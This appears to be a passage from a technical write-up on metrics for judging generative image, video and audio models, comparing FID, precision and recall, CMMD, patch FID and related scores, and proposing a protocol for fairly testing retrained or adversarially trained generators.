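Precision and recall separately measure the fidelity and diversity that FID combines into one number. An evaluator draws a ball around the features of each real picture, large enough to reach one of its nearest real neighbours. Precision is the share of generated pictures whose features fall inside any of these balls. Recall is the share of real pictures whose features fall inside balls drawn the same way around generated pictures. If a generator stops producing half of its subjects, its recall falls, but its precision can stay the same. Precision can also miss mild blur, because slightly blurred pictures may still fall inside the balls.

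Chen's measure, ZID, adds the missing sign by comparing how alike the generated pictures are to one another with how alike the real ones are. Chen tested it on two generators while increasing guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow their labels more closely but reduces variety. The sign correctly indicated the loss of variety at high guidance.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt by the similarity of their vectors. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) reports that this score often stops rising on prompts that combine several objects. The paper instead uses the VQA score, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. The VQA score would be a better test of whether an altered text encoder still distinguishes a red cube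 on a blue one from a blue cube on a red one.

CMMD replaces both the features and the formula of FID. It uses CLIP features and a kernel k, which is near 1 for similar pictures and near 0 for different ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here x and x′ are real pictures, and y and y′ are generated ones. If the generated pictures become too alike, the middle term grows. CMMD has an unbiased estimate and doesn't assume that features follow a bell curve. *M3-Score* (2026) reports that CMMD's designers found cases where FID contradicted human judges, or even improved when they distorted pictures, while CMMD behaved consistently. But CLIP learned from captions, which rarely mention fine texture, so CMMD may also understate lost detail.

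Patch FID measures detail more directly because it scores small crops instead of whole images shrunk to fit Inception. When Lin and colleagues added a discriminator to a pixel diffusion model, patch FID improved from 27.91 to 24.38, CMMD from 0.836 to 0.736 and recall from 0.361 to 0.406.

A picture's power falls with spatial frequency f roughly as 1/f^α. Real photographs had an α of about 2.19. The original model had 2.59, a sign of too little fine detail, and the fine-tuned one had 2.24. But the right amount of fine detail was not enough to match the fine-tuned model's FID of 28.59, because sharpening the original model's pictures with an ordinary filter to match the fine-tuned model's spectrum lowered FID only from 33.27 to 32.3 at best.

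Automatic scores that rate an image without a reference need particular care because they can rate generated images above real photographs. On TOPIQ, real photographs scored 0.57, the original model 0.711 and the fine-tuned model 0.768.

People can judge many visible faults at once. Evaluators usually show them two pictures for the same prompt and ask which is better. ImageReward is a network that predicts such choices, and its scores match human rankings more closely than FID or the CLIP score does, according to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025). But someone who sees one pair at a time can't tell when a model's output lacks variety, for example when every dog it generates looks the same.

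The table gives the likely response of each measure when only one kind of damage occurs.

| Measure | Lost detail | Lost variety | Weaker agreement with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Rises, perhaps too little | Rises | Little change |
| Precision | May fall | Little change | Little change |
| Recall | May fall | Falls | Little change |
| CLIP or VQA score | Little change | No change | Falls |
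| CMMD | Rises, perhaps too little | Rises | Little change |
| Patch FID | Rises | Rises if textures vary less | Little change |
| Power spectrum | α rises | Little change | No change |
| Human preference | Favours the original | Hard to notice | Favours the original, if people see the prompt |

### Measures for video and audio

FVD applies FID's formula to features from a network that recognises actions in short clips. The network can often recognise an action from a single frame, so FVD tends to respond more to how the frames look than to how they change. Evaluators therefore add a smoothness score, which compares neighbouring frames. A generator that freezes the scene would get a perfect smoothness score, so evaluators also need to measure how much motion the video contains. They can measure prompt agreement by scoring each frame and reporting the lowest score alongside the average.

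The audio counterpart of the Fréchet Inception Distance is the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD). Its usual feature network, VGGish, takes audio sampled at 16 kHz, which contains no frequencies above 8 kHz. A music generator could therefore lose the high-frequency shimmer of its cymbals without its FAD getting worse. The CLAP score measures how well a sound matches its caption, as the CLIP score does for images.

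Evaluators should also check the words in generated speech, which they can do by running the output through a speech recogniser and counting the errors. But a ten-word sentence that has lost the word "not" has an error rate of only 10%, so someone should also check whether the meaning is intact. Listeners' ratings remain the best test for hiss, crackle and flat intonation.

### A reporting protocol

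A fair test compares the original generator with three retrained versions, one given extra ordinary training, one trained adversarially, and one trained on random disturbances of the same size as the adversarial ones. The retrained versions should get the same number of hours on the same hardware, because with equal numbers of updates the adversarial version gets more computing time whenever its search for disturbances adds work. Training by the method of Briglia and colleagues takes 2.5 times as long, so the ordinary version should get 2.5 times as many updates. Wang and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates, which is fair for their shortcut because its updates take about as long as ordinary ones.

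Each version then goes through three tests:

1. **Clean prompts.** Generate 50,000 pictures per version, or the same smaller number for all. Publish the FID with the reference set, the software and the score of two real sets of that size. Add recall for variety, patch FID or the power spectrum for detail, and the VQA score for prompt agreement.
2. **Prompts close to the trained failures.** If the training erased one politician, ask for others. If it erased nudity, ask for swimwear, classical statues and medical drawings. For an encoder or a denoising network, use mild everyday damage such as camera noise. Two hundred prompts with five pictures each are too few for FID, so start every version from the same noise, compare the pictures prompt by prompt, and report the worst tenth of the prompts as well as the average.
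3. **Attacks unseen in training.** Use several kinds, since the success rate against one model of Zhang and colleagues ran from 3.52% to 39.44% depending on the attack. Give each attack exact gradients and enough random draws, because a weak search overstates robustness. Rate the pictures from failed attacks too, or a generator that answers every odd prompt with a grey smear will look like a success. Publish the number of attempts: if none of 200 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.
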